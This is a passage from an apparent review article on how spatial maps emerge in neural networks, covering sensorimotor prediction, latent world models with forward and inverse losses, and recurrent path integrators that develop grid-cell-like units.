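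The second world is a square room, 7 units wide, with 16 simple objects in random colours arranged in a slightly irregular grid. An arm with three half-unit segments moves a camera in a horizontal plane. The camera takes a colour image of 16 by 16 pixels, which the network receives as a list of 768 numbers with no indication of which pixels are adjacent. The camera always faces the same way, so only its position changes.

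### Three ways to explore

In each world, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz collected 150,000 transitions between randomly chosen postures, under three conditions:

- The environment moves during each transition, after the first image and before the second. The same change of posture can then lead to almost any change of image.
- The environment never moves.
- The environment moves only between transitions. Each transition takes place in a still environment, but the environment is in a different position for the next one.

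They trained 50 networks for each combination of world and condition. In the grid, networks trained with movement during transitions couldn't predict the next reading and predicted the average instead. Their representations had an arbitrary structure, and the networks mapped motor commands that differed only in the useless third number to different points.

When the grid stayed still, those redundant commands mapped to a single point. The points formed a bent, unevenly spaced surface on which each position kept its real neighbours. When the grid moved only between transitions, the spacing also became regular. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) could then align the representation almost exactly with the true positions. The arm showed the same overall pattern, even though its predictor was too small to predict the images accurately.

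The results also held when h had 25 numbers instead of 3, and when the agents had six motors instead of three. In the grid, the six commands passed through different nonlinear functions and a random mixing matrix before determining the position. The new arm had four hinges and two sliding joints.

### How close the match was

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz used two measures of mismatch, both averaged over all pairs of N test postures. The first is meant to capture topology:

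D_topo = (1/N²) Σ (|h_i − h_j| / max|h|) · exp(−50 |p_i − p_j| / max|p|),

where max|h| and max|p| are the largest distances between any two points in the respective spaces. The exponential gives weight to pairs of postures whose camera positions are close, so the measure is large when such pairs have distant representations.

Because of the factor of 50, D_topo gives substantial weight only to pairs that are very close together. In the grid, adjacent positions are 18% of the largest distance apart, so their weight is about 0.00014, compared with 1 for two postures at the same position. In that world, D_topo therefore mainly measures whether redundant commands share a point. A network that merged the redundant commands but scattered the 25 positions at random would also score close to zero. The plots and the second measure provide the evidence that neighbouring positions stay neighbours.

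That measure compares distances. A linear regression first predicts the positions from the representations, giving a fitted position h^(p) for each posture. Then

D_metric = (1/N²) Σ | |h_i^(p) − h_j^(p)| − |p_i − p_j| | / max|p|.

This is the average error in the distance between two positions, as a share of the largest distance. It is zero if the representation is an affine copy of the positions.

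The 2019 paper reports both measures only as plotted curves. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2018), gives approximate values for the distance error from 10 runs in somewhat different worlds. Positions in the grid were square roots of the motor commands, and the arm carried ten distance sensors instead of a camera.

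| Distance error in the 2018 version | Moves during transitions | Never moves | Moves between transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Arm | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.014 |

The grid is simple enough that we can calculate what other representations would score. A representation with no linear relation to position would score 0.45, because the regression would put every posture at the average position. The raw motor commands, used in place of h, would score about 0.09. The "arbitrary" representations scored 0.13, so they still contained a good deal of information about position, presumably carried over from the commands. The still grid's 0.07 is only slightly better than the commands' score. The grid that moved between transitions scored 0.002, far lower than the commands could produce, which makes the regular spacing the strongest result of the experiment.

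### What each condition isolates

In the still environment, a posture always gives the same image, so the predictor can ignore the current posture and image. It can learn which image goes with each posture without using transitions. Smooth variation of the images across positions and the need to encode each posture as three numbers may be enough to explain the topology.

When the environment moves between transitions, the next posture is no longer enough. The network has to use the current image to work out how the environment has shifted. Write G(p) for the image at position p before any shift. If every image identifies one place, the invariance gives

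s_t+1 = G(G⁻¹(s_t) + p_t+1 − p_t).

Only the displacement between the postures now matters. The predictor's first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so if h is an affine copy of p, the same weights can extract the displacement for every pair of postures. If the map were unevenly spaced, later layers would have to correct the displacement differently in each region.

This explains why an even map is convenient, but a large enough predictor could learn those corrections. In their 2018 version, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz noted that the predictor should in theory work with any representation that keeps the necessary information, but left open why training favours the regular one. They expected the spatial layout to help the networks generalize to new transitions, but they didn't measure this, so the benefit remains a hypothesis.

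Actions had perfectly reliable effects in both conditions where the environment stayed still during transitions. The regular metric appeared only in the one where the environment changed position between transitions, so reliable effects alone were not enough to produce it.

The condition with movement during transitions is harder to interpret because actions no longer have consistent effects and, in the grid, nothing about the next reading is predictable beyond its average. If there is nothing to learn about postures, training won't lead the network to arrange them, whatever the role of action. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need data in which the next image is predictable for a reason other than the agent's movement. The arm's room happened to provide such data.

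### Walls, look-alike places and the limits of the map

With the arm, the maps showed some topology even when the room moved during every transition, though they were less accurate than in the other two conditions. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this remaining topology to a border effect. The arm reaches 1.5 units from its base, and the room can shift by up to 1.75 units in each direction. When the arm is stretched to the right, the camera can be anywhere from 0.25 units left of the room's centre to 3.25 units right of it. When the arm is stretched to the left, the camera can be anywhere from 3.25 units left of the centre to 0.25 units right of it, so the two ranges overlap by only half a unit.

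Each posture therefore has its own typical images, and postures with nearby camera positions have similar ones. The network reduces its error by predicting the average image for each posture, which leads it to arrange the postures roughly by position. The wrapped grid does not produce this arrangement, because every square appears equally often in every posture.

This result counts against the claim that learning spatial topology requires consistent actions. The changes from one image to the next were unreliable, but the statistics of what the arm tends to see in each posture still produced an approximate map. The result doesn't count against the same claim about metric structure, because no regular metric emerged in that condition.

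The room also contained places that looked alike. When the room stayed still, the network could give the same representation to distant postures whose images matched, which twisted the map and joined parts that should have been separate. Moving the room between transitions largely fixed this, because two camera positions that give matching images with the room in one place usually give different images once it has shifted.

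Even the network's best maps recover the regularity of space but not its full Euclidean geometry. Comparing displacements shows that two parallel movements are equal, but not how a movement to the right compares with a movement forward. A representation that doubled every rightward distance would satisfy all the constraints, and the regression in D_metric would undo the stretch before measuring any error. Angles can be wrong in the same way, so that squares appear as slanted parallelograms.

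Rotations might supply the missing comparisons, because turning an object by 90 degrees makes a rightward length match a forward one. In the 2019 experiment, neither the room nor the camera turned. Laflaquière and colleagues explain why adding rotations is difficult. A full turn returns to the starting orientation, so the representation of orientation must form a closed loop. The order of rotations and translations also matters, and the movement that compensates for an object's rotation depends on the camera's distance from the centre of that rotation. An earlier study with a similar arm included rotations and represented both position and orientation, but it didn't address the metric.

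Some of the arm's maps were also curved in the three-dimensional representation, although their projection onto the plane matched the true positions. The predictor can give a direction of h zero weight, in which case training does not push the map to be flat along that direction. A plot of h can therefore look more distorted than the part of h that the network uses.

### A mobile base and ten rooms

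A network trained in one room might have learned something specific to that room. Laflaquière (2020), in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*, used the same kind of predictor in ten rooms, one after another, with 10,000 transitions from each. The arm's base now jumped around the room, which changes the images just as moving the room the opposite way would. A fourth motor reading had no effect on the arm and served as a distractor.

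The three conditions followed the earlier design: the base hopped during each transition, never hopped, or hopped only between transitions. To compare the representation with the true positions, Laflaquière averaged

|d(h_i, h_j) − d(p_i, p_j)| · exp(−α d(p_i, p_j))

over pairs of postures, where d is distance as a share of the largest distance. With α = 0, all pairs count equally, so the measure covers the overall metric. With α = 10, it emphasizes short distances. Two positions a tenth of the largest distance apart still get a weight of 0.37, so this version takes account of real neighbours as well as redundant postures.

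Over 30 runs, the short-distance error and the overall error were both high when the base hopped during transitions. When the base never hopped, the short-distance error was low, while the overall error was intermediate and varied widely between runs. When the base hopped between transitions, the short-distance error was equally low and the overall error was the lowest of the three conditions. The encoder had reduced four motor readings to a surface with two intrinsic dimensions.

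When the base never hopped, the networks trained on ten different rooms but still didn't recover the regular metric. Varied camera input didn't make up for never experiencing the same surroundings from different positions of the base.

The resulting coordinates are egocentric: they locate the camera relative to the base and are the same in every room. Information about where the base stands comes only from the current image. These networks also receive the motor state directly, whereas some world models have to infer the action from successive observations, and some recurrent networks learn to represent place without any action input.

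## Actions as displacements in the latent space of predictive models

The arm's network had to predict the next image, but many recent world models predict only that image's latent vector, so they don't have to reproduce details that don't matter for control. A forward model g takes the latent vector z of the current image and an action a, and predicts the next latent vector. If an action such as "one step left" produces the same displacement everywhere in the latent space, the model can predict where a long route leads by adding up the displacements.

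The encoder f and the forward model must satisfy the equation from the ring of rooms, f(a(o)) = g_a(f(o)), where g_a is now the forward model's prediction for action a. For the action to be a displacement, g_a must also shift every latent state z by the same amount, ρ(a), so that g_a(z) = z + ρ(a).

### How prediction alone collapses

Training can encourage the equation by minimizing the forward loss, the average squared gap between its two sides:

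L_fwd = average of ‖g(f(o_t), a_t) − f(o_t+1)‖².

The encoder produces both the input and the target of this prediction, so training can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. If f maps every image to one vector and g always outputs that vector, the loss is zero, but the latent vectors carry no information about the images. Partial collapse also lowers the loss, which falls to a hundredth of its value if all latent vectors and predictions shrink to a tenth of their length. A low prediction error in latent space is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how spread out the latent vectors are.

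Researchers prevent collapse in several ways. Some freeze an encoder that was trained on another task, and some require the model to reconstruct the image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, add a term that pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution. Ivashkov and colleagues instead add an inverse model h, which has to recover the action from two successive latent vectors:

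L_inv = average of ‖h(f(o_t), f(o_t+1)) − a_t‖².

The total loss is L_fwd + λL_inv, and both terms train the encoder. If the encoder collapsed, h would receive the same input for every transition. The prediction with the lowest error would then be the average action, and that error would equal the variance of the actions. In the dot world, each action coordinate is a whole number of pixels from −16 to 16, divided by 16, so the variance is about 0.35 per coordinate. Any lower error requires latent vectors that differ.

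This rules out total collapse, but the model can still lose information. In the ring of eight rooms, suppose the model maps each room and the one opposite it to the same point, leaving four points. "Clockwise" still leads from each point to the next, and two successive points still show which way the agent went. Both losses are zero, yet the model can't tell room 0 from room 4. Ivashkov and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work contains counterexamples of this kind for one-step inverse models, and don't claim their own method is guaranteed to recover the state.

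### Five steps in the dot world

For the dot world, Ivashkov and colleagues trained on 250,000 pairs of 64 by 64 pixel images showing the dot before and after a random displacement. The resulting two-dimensional map was a near-square grid, slightly deformed only near the edges of the canvas, at positions outside the training distribution.

To test the equation over several steps, they encoded one image and applied the forward model five times, feeding each prediction back in. They then encoded the images that the five actions actually produced. The predicted path stayed close to the path of the encoded images throughout. Each action produced a nearly constant shift, so the shift for two actions in a row was roughly the sum of their separate shifts.

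Additive shifts explain why the grid was regular. If equal displacements on the canvas produce equal displacements in latent space, the latent map has to be an affine copy of the canvas. Additive shifts don't explain why the grid was nearly square, since they are also consistent with a slanted grid. A likely reason is that the horizontal and vertical actions had the same range and the same weight in the inverse loss.

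When Ivashkov and colleagues set λ to zero and changed nothing else, the encoder mapped all the test positions to essentially the same point, even though the dot's movements were as reliable as before. Reliable actions and a forward loss were therefore not enough to produce a map.

### What the agent can control

The inverse loss also affects which parts of the scene the encoder keeps. In one variant, a second dot moved at random while the agent controlled the first. The latent space still had only two significant dimensions, because the second dot's position didn't help recover the action and its random jumps couldn't be predicted. In the most complicated variant, the agent moved two dots separately and two more as a pair, while a fifth moved at random. The latent space had six significant dimensions, matching the six numbers in the action.

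In another experiment, Ivashkov and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only which movements counted as actions. They trained an encoder on images of a triangle moving and turning on a white canvas, froze it, and trained a separate decoder to redraw the triangle from the latent vector. When the agent controlled both position and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. When the agent controlled only position and the triangle rotated at random, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place. With no actions, the representation collapsed.

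These results show that the same visual world can yield different representations depending on the agent's actions. They are weaker evidence that spatial geometry needs action, because only the inverse loss prevented collapse, and that loss depends on action labels by design. Scrambling the labels would presumably cause collapse here too, since no encoder could then allow better predictions than the average action.

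### The same method on larger tasks

Ivashkov and colleagues also trained on recorded images from four control tasks, with a 192-dimensional latent space. In TwoRoom an agent passes through a doorway, in Reacher an arm with two joints has to match a target posture, in Push-T an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in OGBench-Cube a robot gripper moves a cube. They compared the inverse loss with the Gaussian term of Maes and colleagues and with the forward loss alone. Linear probes gave the following R² on held-out images:

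| Quantity | Inverse loss | Gaussian term | Forward loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, agent position | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.832 |
| Reacher, joint angles | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.647 |
| Push-T, agent position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.293 |
| Push-T, block orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.202 |
| Cube, cube position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.706 |

The forward-only encoders did not collapse completely, unlike the one in the dot world. The inverse loss did worst on the orientation of the block in Push-T, which the agent can change only by pushing. The inverse model can often predict the action from the agent's own movement, so it may need little information about the block.

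The latent spaces differed more in shape than in probe scores. With the inverse loss, most of the variation lay in a few directions. In TwoRoom, the top two components formed a floor plan with an empty band where the wall stood. In Reacher, the two joint angles lay on a torus that spanned four dimensions, so the "displacement" there has to be a rotation, as in the ring of rooms. With the Gaussian term, which rewards spreading the variance out, the spectrum had no sharp drop and the layout was harder to see. The state was still easy to read out, so a model can hold this information without a compact map.

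Ivashkov and colleagues also tested these spaces for planning. The planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal, tries out action sequences in the forward model, and picks one whose predicted end point lies close to the goal in latent space. The inverse loss and the Gaussian term performed about equally well on the three two-dimensional tasks, but on the cube task the inverse loss reached 84% success and the Gaussian term 59%. However, Ivashkov and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task, from 0.1 to 30, while keeping the weight of the Gaussian term fixed. Their models also used one frame of history on the cube task, whereas Maes and colleagues use three. These choices may account for part of the advantage.

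Designers can also build the structure of movements into the latent space instead of relying on training to produce it. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) does this for environments with rotations and translations, and reports that its models predict latent transitions better than fully unstructured ones.

### Egocentric and allocentric actions

The dot world's actions are allocentric, meaning that a rightward displacement points the same way on the canvas wherever the dot is. Animals and robots mostly use egocentric commands such as "turn left" or "step forward", so where a step leads depends on which way the body faces.

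*World structure emerges from inferring basic actions for goal-directed behavior*, a conference abstract by Haimerl, Paton and McNamee (2025), compares egocentric and allocentric action sequences. Its network is a multi-step inverse model that takes the current view and the view at a goal, and outputs the whole sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The network computes this sequence from the difference between the latent vectors of the two views. Although the training data contained no explicit allocentric map, spatial order emerged when the sequences were egocentric, but not when they were allocentric.

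This result is surprising, because the difference between two positions on a map already gives the allocentric direction of travel. Haimerl and colleagues start from the idea that long egocentric sequences are hard to decode, and that a "straightened" latent space makes this easier. Reading actions from a difference vector already favours such a space, but that was part of the design, so it doesn't obviously explain the contrast. The abstract gives no effect size. In the dot world, allocentric actions can also produce an orderly map under a different objective, so the finding probably depends on the task and the architecture.

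### Position without distance

The planner in the larger tasks relied on latent distance, but a model can represent position well without representing distance well. Černý (2026), in *Latent geometry of world models*, examined this in DreamerV1, a world model that learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. In simple grid mazes, the model's recurrent state encoded the agent's position almost linearly, but the Euclidean distance between two states did not reliably match the true distance between the corresponding positions.

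The two findings are compatible because a linear probe can ignore some directions in the latent space, while the distance between two latent vectors depends on all of them. Suppose a model represents an agent in a maze nine cells wide as (x, y, 10h), where h is 0 if the agent faces north and 1 if it faces south. A probe recovers x and y perfectly, but turning round on the spot moves the latent vector by 10, while crossing the whole maze moves it by only 8. Distance would mislead a planner even if the model encoded only x and y, because two cells on either side of a wall are close in those coordinates, though the walk between them may be long.

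In PointMaze, a larger environment, the distance signal largely disappeared, but the model still represented temporal structure consistently. Černý used that structure to guide exploration without access to the agent's true position. High probe scores on position are therefore not evidence that a model has the kind of map found in the dot world.

### Control without accurate rollouts

Success at a task is also weak evidence that latent actions match real ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if it satisfies the action equation and gives every state its own latent vector, which excludes collapse. They measured how well a model satisfies the equation by predicting several steps ahead from one encoded state and computing the R² between the predictions and the encodings of what really happened.

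In the CartPole task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Two models started with a single image and the true velocities. TD-MPC2, which learns from reward, scored 865 points, although its predictions 30 steps ahead had an R² of only 5%. LeWorldModel's predictions had an R² of 94%, but it scored only 195 points. The parts of TD-MPC2 that choose and evaluate actions may compensate for its poor predictions. LeWorldModel has to plan using its predictions, and swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps.

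The velocities matter because a pole at rest and a pole swinging through the same angle look identical in a single image, so no forward model can predict what an action will do in both cases from the image and the action alone. The encoder in Ivashkov and colleagues' method also takes one frame at a time, and they acknowledge that it can't represent velocity. Their dot has no momentum, which makes the equation unusually easy to satisfy.

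### State signals without reusable action maps

In Yang's tests on the language model Qwen3-4B, the actions emptied a container or filled it with a colour. Filling a container with red gives the same result whether it held blue or green, so the two cases need different displacements. A constant shift therefore fits such actions badly. Its average error at layer 28 was 0.92, hardly better than predicting no change. Affine maps, which can also represent an action that overwrites the old state, had an average error of 0.52.

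The model represented the containers. At layer 28, a probe identified the current state 83% of the time, against 21% for a control with random labels, and replacing activations there changed the output in the expected direction. However, the maps fitted to individual actions did not combine well. Applying two of them in sequence gave an error of 0.81, whereas a single map fitted directly to the pair of actions gave 0.44. Applying only the map for the last action gave 0.69, so including the first action made the prediction worse.

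Affine maps fitted better in earlier layers, with one-step errors of 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.35 at layer 16, but they failed the two-step test there as well. Interventions at those layers had no detectable effect on the output, so Yang's evidence that the model used the state comes from layers where the maps fitted less well.

Qwen3-4B learned from text, where descriptions of actions are often loose, so its failure might reflect its data. Yang therefore also trained transformers from scratch on the 120 possible orders of five items, with ten perfectly reliable actions that each swap two items. The six larger models learned the task, but affine maps fitted on some starting orders didn't transfer to others. The error on withheld orders was about 1, roughly the same as always predicting the average. In this world, consistent actions were not enough to produce reusable affine maps within the training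 budget of 33.6 million examples.

Yang tested mainly affine maps, and only at selected layers and the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-4B. Yang doesn't rule out that the models apply actions nonlinearly, or spread the operation over several tokens or layers.

### Actions that leave the image unchanged

A common test of whether a model uses actions is to give it the wrong ones. If its predictions get no worse, the model seems to be ignoring the actions. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, shows that this inference can fail because the action may have had no visible effect.

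The testbed was a simulated soft object, and each action specified the position and direction of a force pushing it. Subramanian copied the full state of the simulator at 3,000 moments, then ran one copy with the recorded action and the other with an action from a different episode. In 41.5% of cases, the next images were identical in every pixel, although the object's particles had moved differently. The median difference in particle position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. No model trained on these images could learn from a single step to tell such actions apart, and no inverse model could recover them.

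The invisible cases were only part of the explanation. Among the 579 cases with the largest visible differences, changing the action altered the model's prediction far less than it altered the encoding of the real next image. In squared distance, the median response was 0.5% of the correct size in one training run and 2.2% in another. When Subramanian instead shifted the latent state by the same amount as the real encoding had changed, the effect on the prediction was 190 times as large as that of changing the action in the first run and 53 times as large in the second. The models' predictions therefore depended mainly on the current state and little on the action.

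This may have been a reasonable solution for that simulator, since the pushes were weak and their effects died out quickly. The result therefore doesn't show that latent world models in general neglect actions. An action-shuffling experiment needs a separate measurement of how much the shuffled actions change the observations. The exploration experiment with the simulated arm is less affected by this problem because its transitions ran between randomly chosen postures, which usually give visibly different images.

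Subramanian also found a case where low latent error was misleading. Removing the terms that kept the latent vectors spread out reduced the latent error of ten-step predictions by a factor of 8.4, but the one-step predictions had an effective dimension of only about 4 out of 128. The advantage remained after dividing the error by the spread of the latent vectors, so rescaling alone doesn't correct for a latent space that is easy to predict because it contains less information.

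### Long rollouts in cloned mazes

If actions correspond to regular movements in latent space, prediction errors should build up more slowly over long routes. In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better latent layout slows this buildup. Their models had to reproduce the first-person views along a route through a fixed maze, given a starting point and a list of actions.

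One model, built as a diagnostic, used the agent's true position and heading as its latent state and predicted the views almost without error. A model with the same architecture but a standard variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, soon made wrong predictions. Different walls of the same colour look alike, so the autoencoder put distant places close together in latent space. The forward model then "teleported" between them, and on long routes it could keep predicting one coloured wall for thousands of frames.

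Xia and colleagues added two terms to the autoencoder's loss. The slowness term is the average distance between latent vectors from the same short stretch of a route, so it pulls those vectors together. The uniformity term is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between latent vectors from different routes. It pushes those vectors apart, which prevents collapse.

The slowness term penalises large steps, which the action equation does not, so it favours the ring of rooms over the eight-pointed star. The uniformity term is the same for both if the agent visits all rooms equally often, because both use the same eight points.

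With the added terms, rollouts of 63 steps were more accurate for all three forward models Xia and colleagues tried. Probes for position and heading also improved. In the 9 by 9 maze, for example, their mean squared error fell from 0.106 to 0.058. When the researchers sorted the latent vectors into 20 clusters, each cluster mostly covered one connected part of the maze, whereas the standard autoencoder's clusters were scattered. Predictions were still accurate after about 100 steps and occasionally after 400. In a rollout of 10,000 frames, the model kept moving through different parts of the maze instead of getting stuck, although this doesn't show that its predicted position was still correct.

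The encoder never received the actions, which were used only later, when the forward model learned to predict within the finished latent space. The improved layout therefore came from the order of the images in time, as in the rival explanation based on smooth change, although the agent's movement determined that order.

It is less certain how much of the improvement is due to geometry, because the new encoder also combines several past frames, which can distinguish two places that look the same in a single image. The comparison with true coordinates has a similar weakness, because coordinates identify the agent's place in the maze and a single view may not. Even with the added terms, the model still performed much worse than the one with true coordinates.

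## Recurrent networks that track position

A single image often isn't enough to identify a place, as with the look-alike walls in the cloned mazes, but a recurrent network can also use information from earlier steps. Some recurrent networks receive only their own movements and must work out their position from them. Others receive only sensory input, with no record of how they moved. If these networks still form maps, then a network doesn't need to receive its actions to develop spatial geometry.

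### Path integration as a running sum

An agent that starts at position p₀ and moves by v₁, v₂ and so on will, after n steps, be at

p_n = p₀ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n.

An agent tracking its position doesn't have to remember its route, because each new position is the previous one plus the latest movement. After moving three metres east, two north and one west, it is two metres east and two north of its start, whatever the order of the moves. An agent that senses only its turns and forward steps adds up the turns to get its heading, uses the heading to convert each step into a displacement across the room, and adds up the displacements to get its position.

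A path integrator also adds up its errors, so its position estimate drifts unless it is occasionally corrected using a landmark. If each step adds an independent error of about 1 centimetre to each coordinate, each coordinate is typically off by about 10 centimetres after 100 steps.

A recurrent network computes its internal state h from its previous state and the new movement v_t, h_t = F(h_t−1, v_t). It tracks position if a readout can recover the position from h. Two numbers would be enough to store the position, so the task doesn't require an elaborate pattern.

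### How three waves make a hexagonal pattern

In rodents, place cells in the hippocampus each fire at one or a few locations, while grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex each fire at many. A grid cell's firing locations form a triangular lattice across the floor, so each location has six nearest neighbours at the corners of a hexagon. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in how far they are shifted. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

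Three plane waves, each a set of parallel stripes, add up to such a lattice. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be vectors of equal length that point in the directions 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

at each position x. The sum reaches its maximum of 3 where the crests of all three waves meet. Because k₂ = k₁ + k₃, the second wave has a crest wherever the crests of the other two cross, and these crossings form a triangular lattice. If the crests of each wave are 40 centimetres apart, neighbouring peaks are about 46 centimetres apart. Between the peaks the sum falls as low as −1.5, so a unit that fires only above some threshold has separate round firing fields. *Spiking Neurons in a Hierarchical Self-Organizing Map Model* uses the same geometry to explain how a cell could learn the pattern. Among striped inputs with equal spacing, sets of three at 60 degrees to each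 other are active together most often and most strongly.

The phases of the first and third waves, a = k₁·x and b = k₃·x, determine the phase of the second, which is a + b. The phases a and b are independent angles that wrap around after 360 degrees, so together they specify a point on a torus. All the units in a module use the same three waves, so the activity of the whole module lies on that torus. When the agent walks from one peak of a unit's lattice to another, the phases complete whole turns and the module's activity returns to where it started.

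A movement d adds k₁·d to one phase and k₃·d to the other, wherever the agent starts. Each movement therefore rotates the torus by a fixed amount, just as "clockwise" rotated the ring of rooms. One module can't distinguish two places exactly one lattice spacing apart, but modules with different spacings can together. Along a line, for example, a module that repeats every 3 metres and one that repeats every 4 metres produce the same joint activity only every 12 metres.

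### Two path integrators from 2018

In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 noisy recurrent units. At each step, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The training loss penalized squared position error, high activity, and large input and output weights.

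Cueva and Wei then plotted each unit's average activity against the animal's location. Some units were active at several spots on a regular lattice, although nothing in the input was periodic. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats often have triangular grids even in square enclosures. Cueva and Wei suggest that rats raised in a single square environment might develop square grids too. The patterns repeated only a few times, so the walls may have shaped them as much as the summing of movements did. Other units were active along a wall or in bands parallel to one. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like units later, which is roughly the order in which such cells appear in young rats.

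In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger recurrent network to predict the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells from translational and angular velocities in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A layer of 512 linear units connected the recurrent part to these outputs, and dropout silenced a random half of the units at each step. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's average position error was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

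In that layer, the maps of 129 units were significantly more hexagonal than shuffled versions of the same maps. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, each about 1.5 times the one before. Over 100 retrainings, 23% of units on average were grid-like. But no grid-like units emerged without dropout or another form of regularization, so path integration alone did not produce the pattern even in this study. Banino and colleagues also built the network into an agent trained by reward.

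*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, calls the units in that layer only "somewhat griddy". It cites the concern that they are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Smoothness alone can produce apparent structure, as with the arcs that PCA finds in random walks.

Both networks had to output the animal's position, either as coordinates or as place-cell activity, so finding position inside them is trivial by the criteria of Li and colleagues. The form of the representation is more interesting.

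### Is the grid already in the target?

The choice of place-cell targets mattered a great deal. In the simplest version, each output unit has a preferred location, and its target activity falls off around that location as a Gaussian. A difference-of-Gaussians target subtracts a wider Gaussian from the narrow one, leaving a positive centre and a negative surround. A difference-of-softmaxes target scales each Gaussian so that its activities sum to 1 across all output units before subtracting.

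*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) explains mathematically why the surround matters. Training to match the targets favours the leading eigenvectors of a table of how similar the targets are at every pair of positions. If that similarity depends only on the displacement between the positions, the eigenvectors are waves, for the same reason that PCA finds waves in smooth data. With plain Gaussian bumps, the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the favoured activity is nearly uniform across the room. Subtracting a wider bump weakens the long waves most, so an intermediate wavelength has the largest eigenvalue. The widths of the bumps determine that wavelength and therefore the spacing of any grid.

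Waves of that length are equally favoured in every direction, but in the theory, the requirement that activity can't be negative selects three of them, 60 degrees apart. This requirement is a nonlinearity that effectively multiplies waves together, and the product of waves k₁ and k₃ contains the wave k₁ + k₃, which is k₂. Each pair in the hexagonal set therefore reinforces the remaining wave. Two waves at right angles don't reinforce a third wave in this way, because their sum has a different wavelength.

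Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often path integration leads to grid cells. They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, optimizer, regularization and target, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold.

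Most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. No grids formed when the targets were plain Gaussian bumps or Cartesian coordinates, which Cueva and Wei had used. Grids formed only with difference-of-softmaxes targets and a small subset of difference-of-Gaussians targets that closely resembled them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a series of earlier papers described their targets as a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the targets as described did not form grids.

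Schaeffer and colleagues then densely searched the amplitudes for which the theory allows grids. One of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the networks with softmax targets, and two runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did poorly. Almost every network that did form grids had only one module, and its spacing changed with the width the researchers had chosen for the targets. Real place cells differ in width, and many have several firing fields. When the targets were given these properties, the networks tracked position equally well, but the grids disappeared.

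Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agree with the theory, arguing that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers had inserted the grids through mechanisms unrelated to path integration.

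The reply defends a theory about a particular kind of target, so it is compatible with the finding that most path integrators have no grids. The two groups do disagree about how reliably grids form when the theory allows them, and about how much a model explains if its target has to be chosen so carefully. The second question is partly about biology, because the theory needs place cells whose similarity depends only on displacement, while according to Schaeffer and colleagues, real place cells over-represent borders, landmarks and rewards. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) notes that, as far as its authors know, these assumptions had not been tested quantitatively in biological data before.

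A reviewer's published comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* argues that it is circular to use the same trained network to establish both the function of grid cells and the biological constraints that produce them, since almost any mismatch can be removed by adjusting the proposed function or the constraints. Researchers who already know the constraints can use a network to test a proposed function, and those who already know the function can use one to find which constraints produce grids.

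Grid cells and path integration also occur separately in other models. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), a network with no recurrent connections, and therefore no memory of past movements, developed grid-like maps. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path-integrates without grid cells.

Path integration may still explain why grid units share an orientation. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, objectives that reward only an efficient code for position can produce hexagonal units, but their lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them. When the lattices share axes, a movement changes the same phases on the torus by the same amounts in every unit, so one velocity signal can update the whole module.

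### Equal steps in every direction

A later proposal derives the hexagons from a condition on distances. In Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, a vector v(x) represents the position x, and a recurrent network turns it into v(x + Δx) when the agent moves by Δx. The condition is that, for small movements,

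‖v(x + Δx) − v(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖,

where s is a constant. A centimetre of movement then shifts the activity by the same distance in every direction. Xu and colleagues call this a conformal isometry. They impose it by rescaling each movement before it enters the network, dividing it by the rate at which activity would otherwise change in that direction.

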